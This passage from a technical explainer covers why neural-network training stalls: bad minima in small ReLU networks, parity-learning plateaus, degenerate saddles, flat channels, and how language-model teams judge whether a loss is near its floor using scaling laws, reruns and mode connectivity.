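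Wang points out that training can still fail, because a run can approach the exceptional set from outside. For example, the exceptional set of the single-neuron loss is the line w = 1, which has no area, and everywhere else a zero gradient means zero loss. The 30% of runs that fail all start away from this line and converge to it. The bad minima on the line attract nearby points, unlike strict saddles, where noiseless descent from a random start almost never ends.

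### When every restart fails

Restarting works for Safran and Shamir's student networks because some starting points lead to a global minimum. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) describes data for which almost no starting points do. The networks have one input and one hidden layer, and each neuron puts one kink in the graph of the output. The biases all start at zero, a common default, so every kink starts at an input of zero.

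In one of their examples, 300 data points lie on both sides of a gap around zero and follow a curve on each side. A network with 16 neurons could fit them well by moving some kinks out among the data. But during training every kink stayed within 0.2 of zero, while every data point was at least 0.5 from zero. The output therefore remained a straight line on each side, and training found the two best-fitting lines. The errors of these lines average to zero on each side and have no linear trend. Because every neuron is also linear on each side, all the gradients are zero.

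Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that for a large class of such data, the probability of ending in a bad minimum approaches one as the numbers of neurons and examples grow together at suitable rates. They also prove that training fails on some data sets even when the network has more neurons than examples. This doesn't contradict the theorems about extremely wide networks, because those theorems assume conditions on the data. In their experiments, SGD also ended in bad minima.

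A success rate of one in a million would require about three million runs, and here the rate tends to zero. Changing how the weights are initialized is better. Steinwart had earlier suggested placing the kinks at random among the data points, so that training doesn't have to move them there.

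## Learning parity: training that stalls without a bad minimum

The small ReLU networks stopped at true local minima. Training can also stall far from any minimum because the gradient barely depends on the target function, and parity is the standard example.

### A puzzle with no partial credit

In the parity problem, each input is a string of n bits, and the answer depends on a hidden subset of the n positions. The answer is 1 if the input has an even number of ones in those positions and −1 if the number is odd. For example, if the subset is the first and third of three positions, the answer is 1 for 101 and −1 for 110. To predict the answers, a network effectively has to find the subset among 2ⁿ possibilities.

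The parities of any two different subsets of positions agree on exactly half of all inputs. Flipping a bit that belongs to only one subset changes that subset's parity but not the other's, so the inputs form pairs in which the parities agree on one input and disagree on the other. A network that computed the parity of only 14 of the 15 hidden positions would therefore be no more accurate than random guessing.

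In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of n input bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons, more than enough to represent any parity function on n bits. Learning got harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train.

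### Why the gradients are nearly identical

Let p be the network's output, h the right answer and g the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. With the loss ½(p − h)², averaged over all inputs, the gradient of the loss is

average of (p g) − average of (h g).

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. For a single weight, it measures how strongly that weight's entry in g correlates with the parity function. The 2ⁿ parity functions are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squares of the entry's 2ⁿ correlations add up to the average of that entry's square. Because this sum is fixed, the entry can correlate strongly with only a few parities.

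Averaging over subsets and adding up over all weights gives the bound

variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where G² is the average squared length of g. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this for squared loss and for a family of classification losses. It holds for any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help unless it makes G exponentially large.

The bound is weaker when there are fewer candidate subsets. If an engineer knows that the subset contains three of the 30 positions, only 4,060 subsets are possible, and the typical difference between gradients can be as large as G/64.

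### Thirty bits and 32-bit numbers

For n = 30, the variance is at most about 10⁻⁹ G². The part that depends on the subset has a typical length equal to the square root of this, about 3 × 10⁻⁵ G. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 500 times smaller, so rounding alone doesn't hide the signal at 30 bits, but it would at around 48 bits.

Noise from random batches hides the signal much sooner. With 1,000 examples per batch, the gradient noise has a length of about 0.03G, roughly 1,000 times the signal. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

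Shamir (2018), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, uses a similar variance bound to limit what whole training runs can distinguish. For parity with 100 bits, at most one subset in 2⁵² shifts the gradient at any given weights by more than 6 × 10⁻⁸ G. If every gradient can contain an error of that size, the errors can hide the differences between all the other subsets. Training could then follow exactly the same path for a million steps for all but about one subset in four billion. The argument assumes errors that hide as much as possible, and actual rounding may hide less.

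Extra information about the intermediate steps can restore the signal. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When the network learned only from the final answer, training became much slower as they added images, until they saw no progress at all. The network learned much faster when they also trained part of it to recognise each slope.

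### What Kearns's theorem covers

A statistical query returns the average of some function of the input and the right answer, to within a fixed tolerance. Each entry of a full gradient is such an average. Kearns proved that no algorithm can learn all parities efficiently from statistical queries. Furman and colleagues apply this theorem to gradient descent.

The proof uses the same perpendicular axes. For a query with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, at most a million parities can shift the true average by more than the tolerance, so the reply can rule out at most a million subsets. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so an algorithm may need about 10²⁴ queries. With 30 bits, this count guarantees only that about 1,000 queries are needed, so Kearns's theorem alone doesn't explain the stall in the experiment. An ordinary network also doesn't choose its queries to rule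 out as many subsets as possible.

The batch size and gradient precision determine whether the theorem covers SGD. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) studies gradients whose entries lie between −1 and 1 and are rounded to multiples of ρ. If the batch size is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can. If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from individual examples. This limit is 32 examples when ρ = 1/256 and about two million when ρ = 2⁻²⁴.

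Abbe and colleagues use specially built networks, so their result doesn't mean an ordinary network will learn parity if the precision is high enough. In their networks, SGD first extracts single examples from the batch averages, and circuits inside the network then run the other algorithm. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) likewise shows that SGD with small batches can learn parities in polynomial time from carefully constructed starting weights, which don't depend on the hidden subset.

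### Parity is easy for another method

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds the subset quickly if all the answers are correct. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one equation, in which only odd and even matter. For three bits and the subset {1, 3}, three examples could give

- 110: v₁ + v₂ is odd
- 011: v₂ + v₃ is odd
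- 111: v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is even

Comparing the first and third equations shows that v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1.

With 30 bits, about 32 random examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes a few tens of thousands of operations. The difficulty therefore comes from gradient-based training, not a lack of data. Elimination combines individual examples exactly, whereas a gradient averages them. However, a single wrong answer can spoil the solution found by elimination.

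### Flat almost everywhere

The variance bound doesn't depend on whether the loss has bad minima. Shamir gives an example without any, in which the target function is cos(2πw\*·x) for hidden weights w\*, the model is cos(2πw·x), and the inputs are Gaussian. When w\* = (2, 2), the only minima are w\* and −w\*, and both are global.

The average squared error is 1.5 at w = 0, 0 at the two minima, and almost exactly 1 nearly everywhere else. At a distance of 1 from w\*, it is only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ below 1. Shamir counts three points with zero gradient, but the loss also has two strict saddles, at about (1.15, −1.15) and (−1.15, 1.15). They don't affect the conclusion, because a run that starts where the loss is nearly flat has almost no gradient to follow.

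Scaling up the gradient wouldn't solve the problem. Shamir points out that the scaling factor would have to be huge, so the gradient would have to be extremely precise to begin with.

### Tree tensor networks

Furman and colleagues ask whether a model that can represent parities must have bad minima. They study tree tensor networks, which have a table of weights W at each node of a tree. A node with two inputs takes two lists of numbers, u and v, and its output is a list whose entry c is

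Σ W_abc u_a v_b, summed over a and b.

The tree represents the bit 0 as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). If W_abc is 1 when c is the parity of a and b and 0 otherwise, the node outputs the parity of its two bits. A balanced tree of 31 such nodes, with 248 weights in total, computes the parity of 32 bits. Other values of W make a node ignore one of its inputs, so the same tree can represent the parity of any subset of the bits, and Kearns's theorem applies to it.

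The main theorem is that every minimum-norm local minimum of such a network is global and has zero loss. It holds when the loss is squared error averaged over all inputs and the target is realizable, meaning the network can represent it exactly. Weights are minimum-norm if no other weights that produce the same outputs have a smaller sum of squares. For a network that multiplies two weights, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1, but only the first is minimum-norm.

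At any flat point that isn't a global minimum, some connected group of N nodes passes on fewer independent signals than it could. If the point is minimum-norm, we can change all N tables by an amount t in the unused directions so that the effects of changing only some of them cancel. The output then changes by t^N U, where U is a pattern we can choose to reduce the error. For small t this lowers the loss, so the point can't be a local minimum. But the change can be tiny. If N = 10 and t = 0.1, the output changes by only about 10⁻¹⁰.

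### What "minimum-norm" excludes

Without this condition, bad minima can exist. Furman and colleagues construct one in a network with a central table and three outer tables. The target has three entries equal to 1, and the network reproduces two of them. To produce the third, it would have to turn on an unused channel in each outer table. But the central table contains six extra weights that are connected to those channels and currently have no effect.

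Suppose we turn on each channel by 0.1 and set the central weight for the missing entry to 0.1. The change at the missing entry lowers the loss by 0.0001, but errors from the six extra weights raise it by about 0.03. The point is a local minimum with a loss of 1/2. The sum of its squared weights is 14, and setting the extra weights to zero reduces this to 8 without changing the outputs.

That change doesn't affect the loss, but it makes a decrease possible. Furman and colleagues prove that from every point that isn't a global minimum, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Gradient descent without noise still stays at the bad minimum, as it did with the duplicate neurons in the ReLU student.

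In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through minimum-norm points. A penalty on large weights also pulls training towards such points. An ordinary random start generally isn't exactly minimum-norm, so the theorem doesn't rule out bad minima for every run.

Lean has checked the main theorem and the theorem that every flat point with a loss above the global minimum has unused capacity. AI models wrote the Lean proofs, and Furman and colleagues checked that the formal statements matched the paper. The work exposed a gap in the case where the target is zero everywhere, and they fixed it. The Lean proofs don't cover the result about paths or the parity result below.

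### A saddle that needs many changes at once

For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every weight in every table is 1/2. The network then gives "even" and "odd" the same score on every input. They prove that close to this point, the loss can fall by at most

C × (distance moved)^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C, where n is a power of two and at least 4. They describe the point as a saddle of order at least n/2.

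The exponent comes from the nodes that have to change together. A bottom node whose weights are still all 1/2 has the same output for every input, so the network's output doesn't depend on that node's two bits. A function that leaves out even one relevant bit has no correlation with the parity. The top node must also change, because otherwise "even" and "odd" keep the same score. The loss therefore can't fall until all n/2 bottom nodes and the top node have changed.

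With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most 10⁻¹⁷C. If the loss falls as s¹⁷ along the best direction, gradient descent starting from s = 0.1 takes about 4 × 10¹² time units to reach s = 1. If the loss fell as s², as at a strict saddle, this would take about one time unit. The real exponent may be larger, since numerical checks with four and eight bits suggest a saddle of order n − 2.

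This result shows that a loss can be extremely hard to descend from a point that isn't a local minimum. It doesn't prove that such saddles cause the difficulty in Kearns's theorem, because it covers only the parity of all n bits, not of a hidden subset, and only a single point that training may never visit.

### Saddles without negative curvature

A saddle with no negative curvature is called degenerate, and the perturbed gradient descent of Jin and colleagues can stop at one. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) studies how to escape such saddles.

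One of their examples is y³ − 3x²y, whose slope and curvatures are all zero at the origin. Its third derivatives show that the loss falls in some directions. Another is x²y + y². At the origin, its curvature is 0 along x and 2 along y, and its third derivative along x is zero, so the origin passes a test for a minimum based on the first three derivatives. But the function equals −x⁴/4 along the curve y = −x²/2, so the origin isn't a minimum.

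Anandkumar and Ge call a point a pth-order local minimum if moving a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(p+1). They give an algorithm that always converges to a third-order local minimum and finds an approximate one in polynomial time. It finds directions with small curvature but a large third derivative, and moves along them. Reaching a third-order local minimum still isn't enough for parity, because with eight or more bits the saddle in the tree tensor network is already one.

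Anandkumar and Ge prove that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, even for well-behaved functions. The difficulty is easiest to see where the first three derivatives vanish. The fourth-order term there is a polynomial in all the weights, and deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard. This is why telling saddle points from local minima is NP-hard in general.

### Channels that never end

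A run can also appear to have settled while its loss is still falling very slowly. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes long channels in which two neurons become more and more alike while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative.

Let σ be the activation function, and suppose the neurons' weighted inputs are z + ε and z − ε, with output weights 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). Together they contribute

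(σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε))/(2ε),

which approaches the derivative σ′(z) as ε shrinks. In general, the pair acts like one ordinary neuron plus a linear function of the inputs multiplied by σ′(z). If this combination suits the task, shrinking ε keeps improving the fit, but the best fit is only reached with infinite weights.

The channels run parallel to lines of flat points, which come from copying a neuron in a trained network and dividing its output weight between the two copies in different proportions. Most of these lines consist of saddle points. Training runs that start near such a line can move away and enter a channel, though the channel may be some distance from the line.

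The remaining loss in a channel is proportional to ε², so the slope along the growing output weights is proportional to ε³. Each tenfold increase in those weights makes the slope 1,000 times smaller. Martinelli and colleagues followed the descent with accurate numerical solvers, which never stopped in a channel. When they then repeatedly halved ε and resumed the descent, the loss kept falling.

The experiments covered 4,420 small networks with up to three hidden layers and smooth activation functions, all trained from ordinary random starts. The probability of entering a channel was substantial on every data set, and higher when the target function was rougher. Runs that ended in channels had similar final losses to runs that ended at ordinary minima. In one example with two neurons, the global minimum is at the infinite end of a channel, so entering a channel doesn't necessarily lead to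 a bad solution.

In separate experiments on networks without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended on a stretch of a duplication line where every point is a true local minimum. Adding biases removed almost all of these.

SGD and Adam get stuck near the entrance of a channel. The loss is nearly flat along the channel, but the curvature across it grows like 1/ε². Training can't continue once this curvature reaches 2 divided by the step size. If the curvature is exactly 1/ε² and the step size is 0.01, this happens at ε ≈ 0.07, while the output weights are still moderate. The run then appears to have reached a flat local minimum. A penalty on large weights can also stop training partway along the channel.

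### Telling the cases apart

An engineer can keep training, measure the curvature and watch whether the weights grow. With exact gradients and small steps, these checks typically give the following results.

| Where the run is | Longer run | Curvature | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad local minimum | No further drop | None negative | Settle |
| Strict saddle | A drop, usually soon | Clearly negative in some direction | Move away |
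| Degenerate saddle | A drop, possibly extremely late | None negative | Barely move at first |
| Channel | Ever slower decline | Tiny along the channel, increasingly large across it | Some grow in opposite directions |
| Parity plateau | No drop in any practical time | None clearly negative | Barely move |

If training for longer by noiseless descent with small steps lowers the loss substantially, the run wasn't at a minimum. With SGD, such a drop is weaker evidence, because noise can also carry a run out of a true minimum. A loss that stays flat proves little, since a degenerate saddle can stall training for longer than any fixed number of steps. The log can also miss the slow decline in a channel, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a loss of 0.1 are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart. On parity, even a falling training loss can mislead, because a large network may memorise a small data set without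 finding the subset.

Clearly negative curvature in any direction rules out a minimum. Finding none is only weak evidence for one, because large networks usually have many directions with zero curvature, which could occur at a flat minimum, in a channel or at a degenerate saddle. Measuring the largest curvature as well can help, because in a channel it keeps rising until the step size stops the run.

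**Parameter growth.** Martinelli and colleagues identified a channel when the weights were large, two neurons had nearly parallel input weights, and updates were almost entirely along the channel. Large weights alone aren't enough, because weights also grow in ordinary classification when the network can separate the classes perfectly. Looking only for pairs can miss channels formed by three or more neurons. If SGD or a weight penalty stopped a run early, its weights may not be large. Halving ε by hand and resuming with a smaller step size can show whether the loss can still fall.

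None of these tests reveals much on the parity plateau. An engineer who can generate easier versions of the task will learn more by training on 10, 15 and 20 bits, recording when the loss first drops, and using those times to predict the wait on the full task, as with the first plateau of a deep network. If 20 bits take 10,000 steps and every extra bit doubles the time, 30 bits would take about ten million steps.

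## A language-model run whose lowest possible loss is unknown

On the parity task, an engineer whose run has stalled knows that a perfect network would have zero loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a language model, so when its training loss levels off, an engineer can't tell whether it is close to the best the network can do or far above it.

### When zero is within reach

If a network can reach zero loss on its task, every local minimum with a positive loss is bad. For the six-neuron student, zero was known to be reachable because of the teacher, but a single run that reaches zero can also show this. As *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) points out, when a network trains to zero loss, the same weights minimise the loss on every example, because no example's loss can be negative. If another run of that network on the same data levels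 off at 0.1, the engineer knows that a lower loss is possible.

### Text that no model could predict

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0.

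Suppose the text is a list of fair coin flips. The best model gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, so its average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that always gives heads a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.916. Training can remove the extra 0.223, but no model can avoid the 0.693, which is the entropy of the text. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) splits a language model's loss in the same way, into the inherent entropy of the language and the model's error, but an engineer sees only the sum of the two.

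Now suppose that each flip is the parity of a hidden subset of the 30 flips before it. The lowest possible loss is then essentially zero. But gradient-based training tends to stall on this problem, with the network giving each side a probability of about 1/2, so the loss again stays near 0.693. The two loss curves would look the same, although only the first run has reached its lowest possible loss.

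Real text is partly random and partly governed by rules, and nobody knows how much of the loss of today's models comes from rules they have not learned. The lowest possible loss also depends on the set-up. A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and splitting the text into different tokens changes the loss per token. The lowest loss that a network of limited size can reach may also be higher than the entropy of the text.

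### Using other runs as a yardstick

Without a known floor, a team can still compare its run with what similar runs achieved. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. Their text collection was larger than any of these runs needed, so the models could not lower their loss by memorising repeated text. They fitted the final losses with the formula

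L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. E is the irreducible loss, meant to equal the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the cost of having only N weights, even with perfect training, and B/D^β is the cost of stopping after D tokens. If the terms really mean this, the floor of a particular network is E + A/N^α.

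In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and repeated the fit. They also found the original parameters in the original paper's source files, given to more digits than in print. The table shows both fits applied to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

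| | Original fit | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Cost of limited size, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Cost of limited training, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Implied floor of this network | 1.779 | 1.899 |

Suppose a team trains such a model and gets a final loss of 1.97. That matches the re-estimate's prediction and is about 0.07 above its estimate of the lowest possible loss. But the loss is 0.05 worse than the original fit predicts and 0.19 above that fit's estimate of the lowest possible loss, so a team using the original fit might start looking for a fault.

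Another set of refits, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), uses 217 of the Chinchilla data points and puts the floor, E, between 1.89 and 1.91. Including the earlier fits, estimates from largely the same experiments differ by about 0.2. *Skaling* (2026) explains that such data determine E only weakly, because changes in the other parameters can compensate for a wrong value. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's forecasts also became less accurate the further the target run's compute exceeded that of the runs used for the fit.

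### The yardstick has bad minima too

Finding the five parameters is itself a non-convex minimisation problem. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a gradient-based method from a grid of starting points and kept the best result. But they averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the quantity they were minimising hundreds of times smaller, and the method stopped before it had converged. The same mistake made their published uncertainty interval far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

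Even without that mistake, the usual procedure can miss the best fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested it on four published sets of runs, using 3,125 starting points for each. The procedure's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the lowest possible.

They know the lowest possible error because an algorithm certifies it to within a chosen tolerance ε. They first rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter never lowers the predicted loss of any run in the data. Within any box of parameter values, each run's predicted loss is then lowest at the corner where every parameter is smallest and highest at the corner where every parameter is largest. Suppose a box allows predictions between 1.8 and 2.2 for a run whose measured loss was 2.5. Every fit in that box misses the run by at least 0.3. Combining these minimum misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting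 error anywhere in the box. If the bound is worse than the best fit so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it may split the box in two and repeat the test on each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than ε.

In the worst case, the number of boxes grows like (1/ε)⁵. This is manageable with five parameters, but applying the same method to a network's weights would make the exponent the number of weights, as in the earlier bounds on certification.

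A forecast can remain uncertain even when the fit is certified. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors were within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the scale of the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75.

### A fault that every run shares

Suppose every run used to fit a scaling law settles 0.1 above the best loss its network could reach. If we raise E by 0.1 and leave the other four parameters alone, the formula fits the measured losses as well as it would have fit the best ones. It also accurately predicts new runs that have the same gap. We therefore can't tell from a curve fitted to similar runs whether they all miss a better basin, because the gap becomes part of E. If the gap shrinks as the models grow, it can become part of A/N^α instead.

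The fitted E seems to contain more than the entropy of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher irreducible loss for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens, than for ordinary models, which generate text from left to right. The entropy of a text doesn't depend on the model. Part of the difference may arise because a diffusion model's loss is usually an upper bound on the quantity that an ordinary model's loss measures.

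Hoffmann and colleagues describe a real case in which every run shared a fault. In an earlier scaling study, Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for shrinking the step size in every run, regardless of the length of training they wanted to study. Losses taken from the middle of a run were too high because the steps were still large. From these results, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that ten times more compute called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more text. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found that model and text should grow equally. The fault was a poor schedule rather than a bad minimum, but it was similarly hard to notice because the losses still followed a smooth curve.

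### Proof by a better run

A team has to change its training method to expose a fault that all its runs share. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 417 million and 1.4 billion weights using two versions of gradient descent, Adam and AdamW. The AdamW runs finished with lower losses, which proves that the Adam runs had not reached the lowest loss possible for those networks.

A smaller network can sometimes provide the same proof. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train two models. One had 4.74 billion weights, close to the best size according to Kaplan and colleagues' results, and the other had 2.80 billion and was trained on more text. The smaller model reached the lower loss. A network that is larger in every dimension can essentially copy a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, so the larger model's lowest possible loss was below the loss it reached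 in training.

Neither comparison shows that the worse run was at a local minimum. Language-model runs usually end when the compute budget runs out, often while the loss is still falling slowly. The term B/D^β is an estimate of how much this raises the final loss, and for Chinchilla it is 0.075 or 0.142, depending on the fit.

The lowest possible loss is at most the best loss any run has reached, but training runs can't establish a lower limit on it. A team that has stopped finding improvements therefore doesn't know whether any are left.

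### How closely repeated runs agree

A random seed determines a run's starting weights and the order of its data, so training again with a new seed is the language-model version of a restart. The final losses are usually very close. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the final losses of five runs of a 50-million-weight model had a standard deviation of 0.0027. For a 300-million-weight model, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 over five runs. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076 and changing only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source of randomness alone produces most of the spread.

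Few teams repeat larger runs. *SPICE* (2026) uses one seed for each setting because of the cost. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for models with up to 3.1 billion weights and notes that this is uncommon. In one of its settings with 1.3 billion weights, two runs converged and the third diverged.

Training runs can agree closely on a loss even when a lower one is possible. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports training a model with 1.5 billion weights on three different samples of a billion tokens each, with many passes over each sample. With batches of 256, the three losses on new text were 3.037, 3.043 and 3.042. With batches of 64, smaller steps and more passes, the same network reached about 2.977 for all three samples. The improvement was around 20 times the standard deviation of the first three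 losses. Because these are losses on new text, some of the improvement may reflect better generalisation rather than a lower training loss.

Even when a few runs agree, there could also be a better basin that is quite easy to reach. By the same arithmetic as for restarts of the small ReLU networks, three agreeing runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only better basins that more than 63% of seeds would reach. With ten agreeing runs, the limit is 26%. With the 20-neuron ReLU network, three runs would all have ended in a bad minimum 83% of the time.

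### Fifty runs and two failures

Finding rare failures takes more runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All fifty runs used the same settings and lasted 143,000 steps, with about two million tokens per step.

Only two of the runs had accuracy on multiple-choice tasks more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both models had 410 million weights, and in both runs the loss had suddenly jumped during training. Two failures are too few to tell whether larger models fail more often.

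To see how the failures developed, van der Wal and colleagues calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and sorted the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order. The two failed runs entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later fell back to an earlier state. They began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped, but this was of limited use as a warning because reliably predicting final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

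A sudden jump in the loss is more typical of unstable training than of a run stuck at a minimum. Zhou and colleagues deliberately produced such jumps in models with 93 million and 170 million weights by cutting the usual warmup, the early period when the step size gradually grows, to 16 steps. The loss jumped and then stayed flat for a while. The curvature is extremely high at the start and soon falls, so steps that are safe later in training are too large at first. An engineer who sees an early plateau therefore has reason to try a longer warmup before blaming a bad minimum. It is unclear whether the two failures had the same cause.

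### Low-loss paths between separate runs

Two runs with the same loss could be in separate basins or in different parts of one long valley. The simplest test is to average their weights in varying proportions and measure the loss at each one. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that a straight line between separately trained networks often crosses a severe loss barrier.

Sometimes this happens only because the neurons are in a different order. For example, if a network computes [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, averaging its weights with those of a copy whose two neurons are swapped gives [x₁ + x₂]₊. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, both original networks output 1, but the averaged network outputs 0. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore aligns two networks before joining them, by changing their weights in ways that leave their outputs the same.

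Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, combined alignment with a path with one bend, and trained the position of the bend to keep the loss low. They tested this on small GPT-2 language models and five collections of text. For models trained with AdamW, even after alignment, the barrier was between 0.26 and 0.45 along a straight line, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 along the bent path. They also joined an AdamW model with a validation loss of 3.51 to a model trained with a newer method, Muon, that had a loss of 3.48. The loss was at most 3.55 at the points they report along this path.

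If the loss is no higher between those points, it needs to rise by only about 0.04 on the way from the AdamW model to the slightly better Muon model. This is good evidence that no high barrier separates the two. But the whole valley could lie well above the global minimum, so this isn't evidence that either model is close to it. Training may also fail to follow the path, because Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab found that noise can push the weights back towards its ends.

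A barrier doesn't show that a solution is bad, either. Zhang, Kim and colleagues construct a dataset on which AdamW and Muon favour different solutions for a two-neuron network. Both solutions have zero loss, but every path between them reaches a loss of at least 1/2. A team may also fail to find a low-loss path that exists. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods often failed to connect separately trained networks reliably.

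### A global minimum that nobody wants

So far, a bad minimum has meant one with a high loss. A network can also have the lowest possible training loss and still perform badly on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such networks in two stages. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network to memorise the labels. Then they trained it on the original images with the correct labels, using plain SGD.

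After this treatment, the image classifier ResNet18 fitted every training label in CIFAR-10, just as it did from an ordinary random start. But it classified only 56.0% of new images correctly, compared with 84.8% from the random start. SGD had moved the weights away from the memorising network by only about a fifth of their overall size, because a small correction was enough to fit the right labels.

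Two common techniques, penalising large weights and training on randomly shifted and mirrored images, repaired almost all the damage. With both, accuracy on new images was 94.2% after the bad start and 94.7% after the ordinary one. Both techniques change the loss that training minimises, so the memorising solution no longer has such a low loss. Knowing the lowest possible value of the original training loss would not have helped, because both networks had practically reached it.

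Later studies of language models found milder versions of the same problem. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights had similar losses on Wikipedia text, but their accuracy on other tests varied greatly. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models' individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Models that differed only in their seed had similar overall accuracy, but their kappa was about 0.5. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with three billion weights. But the effect of an extra training stage on grammar-test scores ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed.

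### What a team can check

Measurements at the final weights are harder to make on large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) explains that even the largest curvature of the loss takes too much computation to measure directly in large language models. It introduces a measure that needs less computation and applies it to models with up to seven billion weights. The measure helps an engineer choose a step size, but finding a direction that lowers the loss requires the most negative curvature.

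*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) describes measurements of the loss's curvature along thousands of random directions in the space of Qwen3-8B's eight billion weights. Some curvatures were strongly negative and others strongly positive. However, the loss came from classifying film reviews, not predicting ordinary text, so the measurements don't show whether the original training had reached a minimum.

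| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient over a very large batch | A clearly nonzero gradient means the run has not settled | A tiny one also occurs at saddles and on plateaus |
| Curvature | A clearly negative direction rules out a minimum | Finding none in a sample of directions proves little |
| A random kick, smaller steps or longer training | A lasting drop in loss means the run could still improve | No drop is what a bad minimum and a global one would both show |
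| New seeds | A clearly lower loss proves that the old run was above the floor | Agreement doesn't exclude rare basins or a shared fault |
| Other optimisers, schedules and batch sizes | A lower training loss gives a new upper limit on the floor | Failure covers only the settings tried |
| Scaling-law forecast | A loss far above it marks the run as unusual | A normal loss may still be far above the floor |
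| Low-loss path to another run | The climb between the two is at most the height of the path | Both ends may be bad, and a failed search proves no barrier |
| Tests on real tasks | Performance on those tasks | How close the training loss is to its floor |

Smaller steps are worth trying early, because the noise in SGD keeps the loss above the bottom of the basin. If the loss then falls, the team may only be reducing this noise rather than moving to a better basin. The team needs repeated runs to confirm an improvement of a few thousandths, since changing the seed alone can produce a difference that large.

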